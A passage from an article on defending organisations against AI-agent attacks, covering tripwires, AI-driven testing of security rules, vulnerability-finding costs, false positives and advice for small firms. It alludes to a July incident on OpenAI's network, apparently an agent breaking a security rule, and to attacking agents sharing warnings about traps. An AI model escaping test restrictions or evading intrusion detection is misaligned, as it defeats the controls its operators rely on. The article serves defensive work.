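The NCSC recommends friction controls, including bot challenges and limits on requests and new accounts. These make sense against attackers who move on when a target takes too much effort. The tripwires it recommends may be more valuable. A tripwire can be a false password placed where no legitimate user would look, so any use of it is by itself a strong sign of an intrusion. Help Net Security reports that Ireland's cyber security agency expects agents to trigger such traps because current tools prioritize speed over stealth. Agents that share findings could warn one another about a trap, but only after one of them has set off the alarm.

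### Testing the rules continuously

OpenAI's most ambitious recommendation is that organisations use their own AI agents to keep trying to break their key security rules, such as a rule that no test job can reach the internet. The July test was an accidental experiment of this kind on OpenAI's own network.

Reviewing defenses on paper isn't enough, because a review can count a protection that doesn't apply. Carlini and colleagues' model found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that appeared harmless because a standard protection should have covered it. They learned that the protection did not cover that piece of code only when the model built a working attack.

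About a thousand such test runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost Anthropic just under $20,000, and several hundred against a widely used video program cost roughly $10,000. Dealing with the results was a greater burden than paying for the runs. Fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic's team had found by April had been fully repaired, partly because people check the most serious reports before sending them out.

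False positives make this worse. Cloudflare, a network and security company, has had to build several validation stages for AI findings because they come without the confidence estimates a good human researcher gives. Carlini and colleagues report no false positives among the memory flaws they found, but they had a tool that confirms memory errors. No comparable tool exists for faulty permissions, so tests of security rules are likely to produce more false positives. The work can still be worthwhile. Two pilot programmes helped the UK government find and patch over 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar.

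*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) extends the cost argument by treating security as a matter of how much each side spends on computing. On this view, widely used free software may become safer than anything a single company writes for itself, because many users can pay to test it. The essay acknowledges that such software also attracts more spending by attackers. Because it is a shared component, one undiscovered flaw would expose all of its users at once.

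### Old advice and small firms

Most of these controls, such as least privilege, segmentation and patching, were standard advice long before language models, and the NCSC titled its guidance *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. OpenAI says the fundamentals are as vital as ever. But organisations don't always follow this advice, and those that relied on attackers being too busy could neglect it for years without harm. Agents also make hidden addresses and slow patching less useful, and make it more important to cancel unused credentials and close shared stores.

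The harder objection is that small organisations can't staff these defences. Elastic found that two-thirds of security teams lose a full day each week combining data from separate tools, and the accounting firm has no security team at all. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's announcement asked whether firms without powerful computers were helpless, and another replied that GLM-5.2 can run on four small machines at modest cost. Even if that is right, a small firm would still need someone who knows what to ask the model.

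Roth proposes "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to what people need for their jobs. A firm would keep an open service, plug-in or long-lived credential only if it had a good reason to. Removing services suits a small firm because nobody then has to monitor them at weekends. Roth adds that this doesn't replace basics such as offline backups and faster updates.

The accounting firm could do most of this in an afternoon. It could switch off the remote-access program, turn on automatic updates, take the backup password off the reception computer and give the backup account read-only access to files. It could also keep one copy of the records on a disk that stays unplugged. An intruder who tricked the receptionist into running a program would then control a computer with no client data and no useful passwords. The receptionist would have to stop working from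 home unless the firm paid for a safer way to connect.
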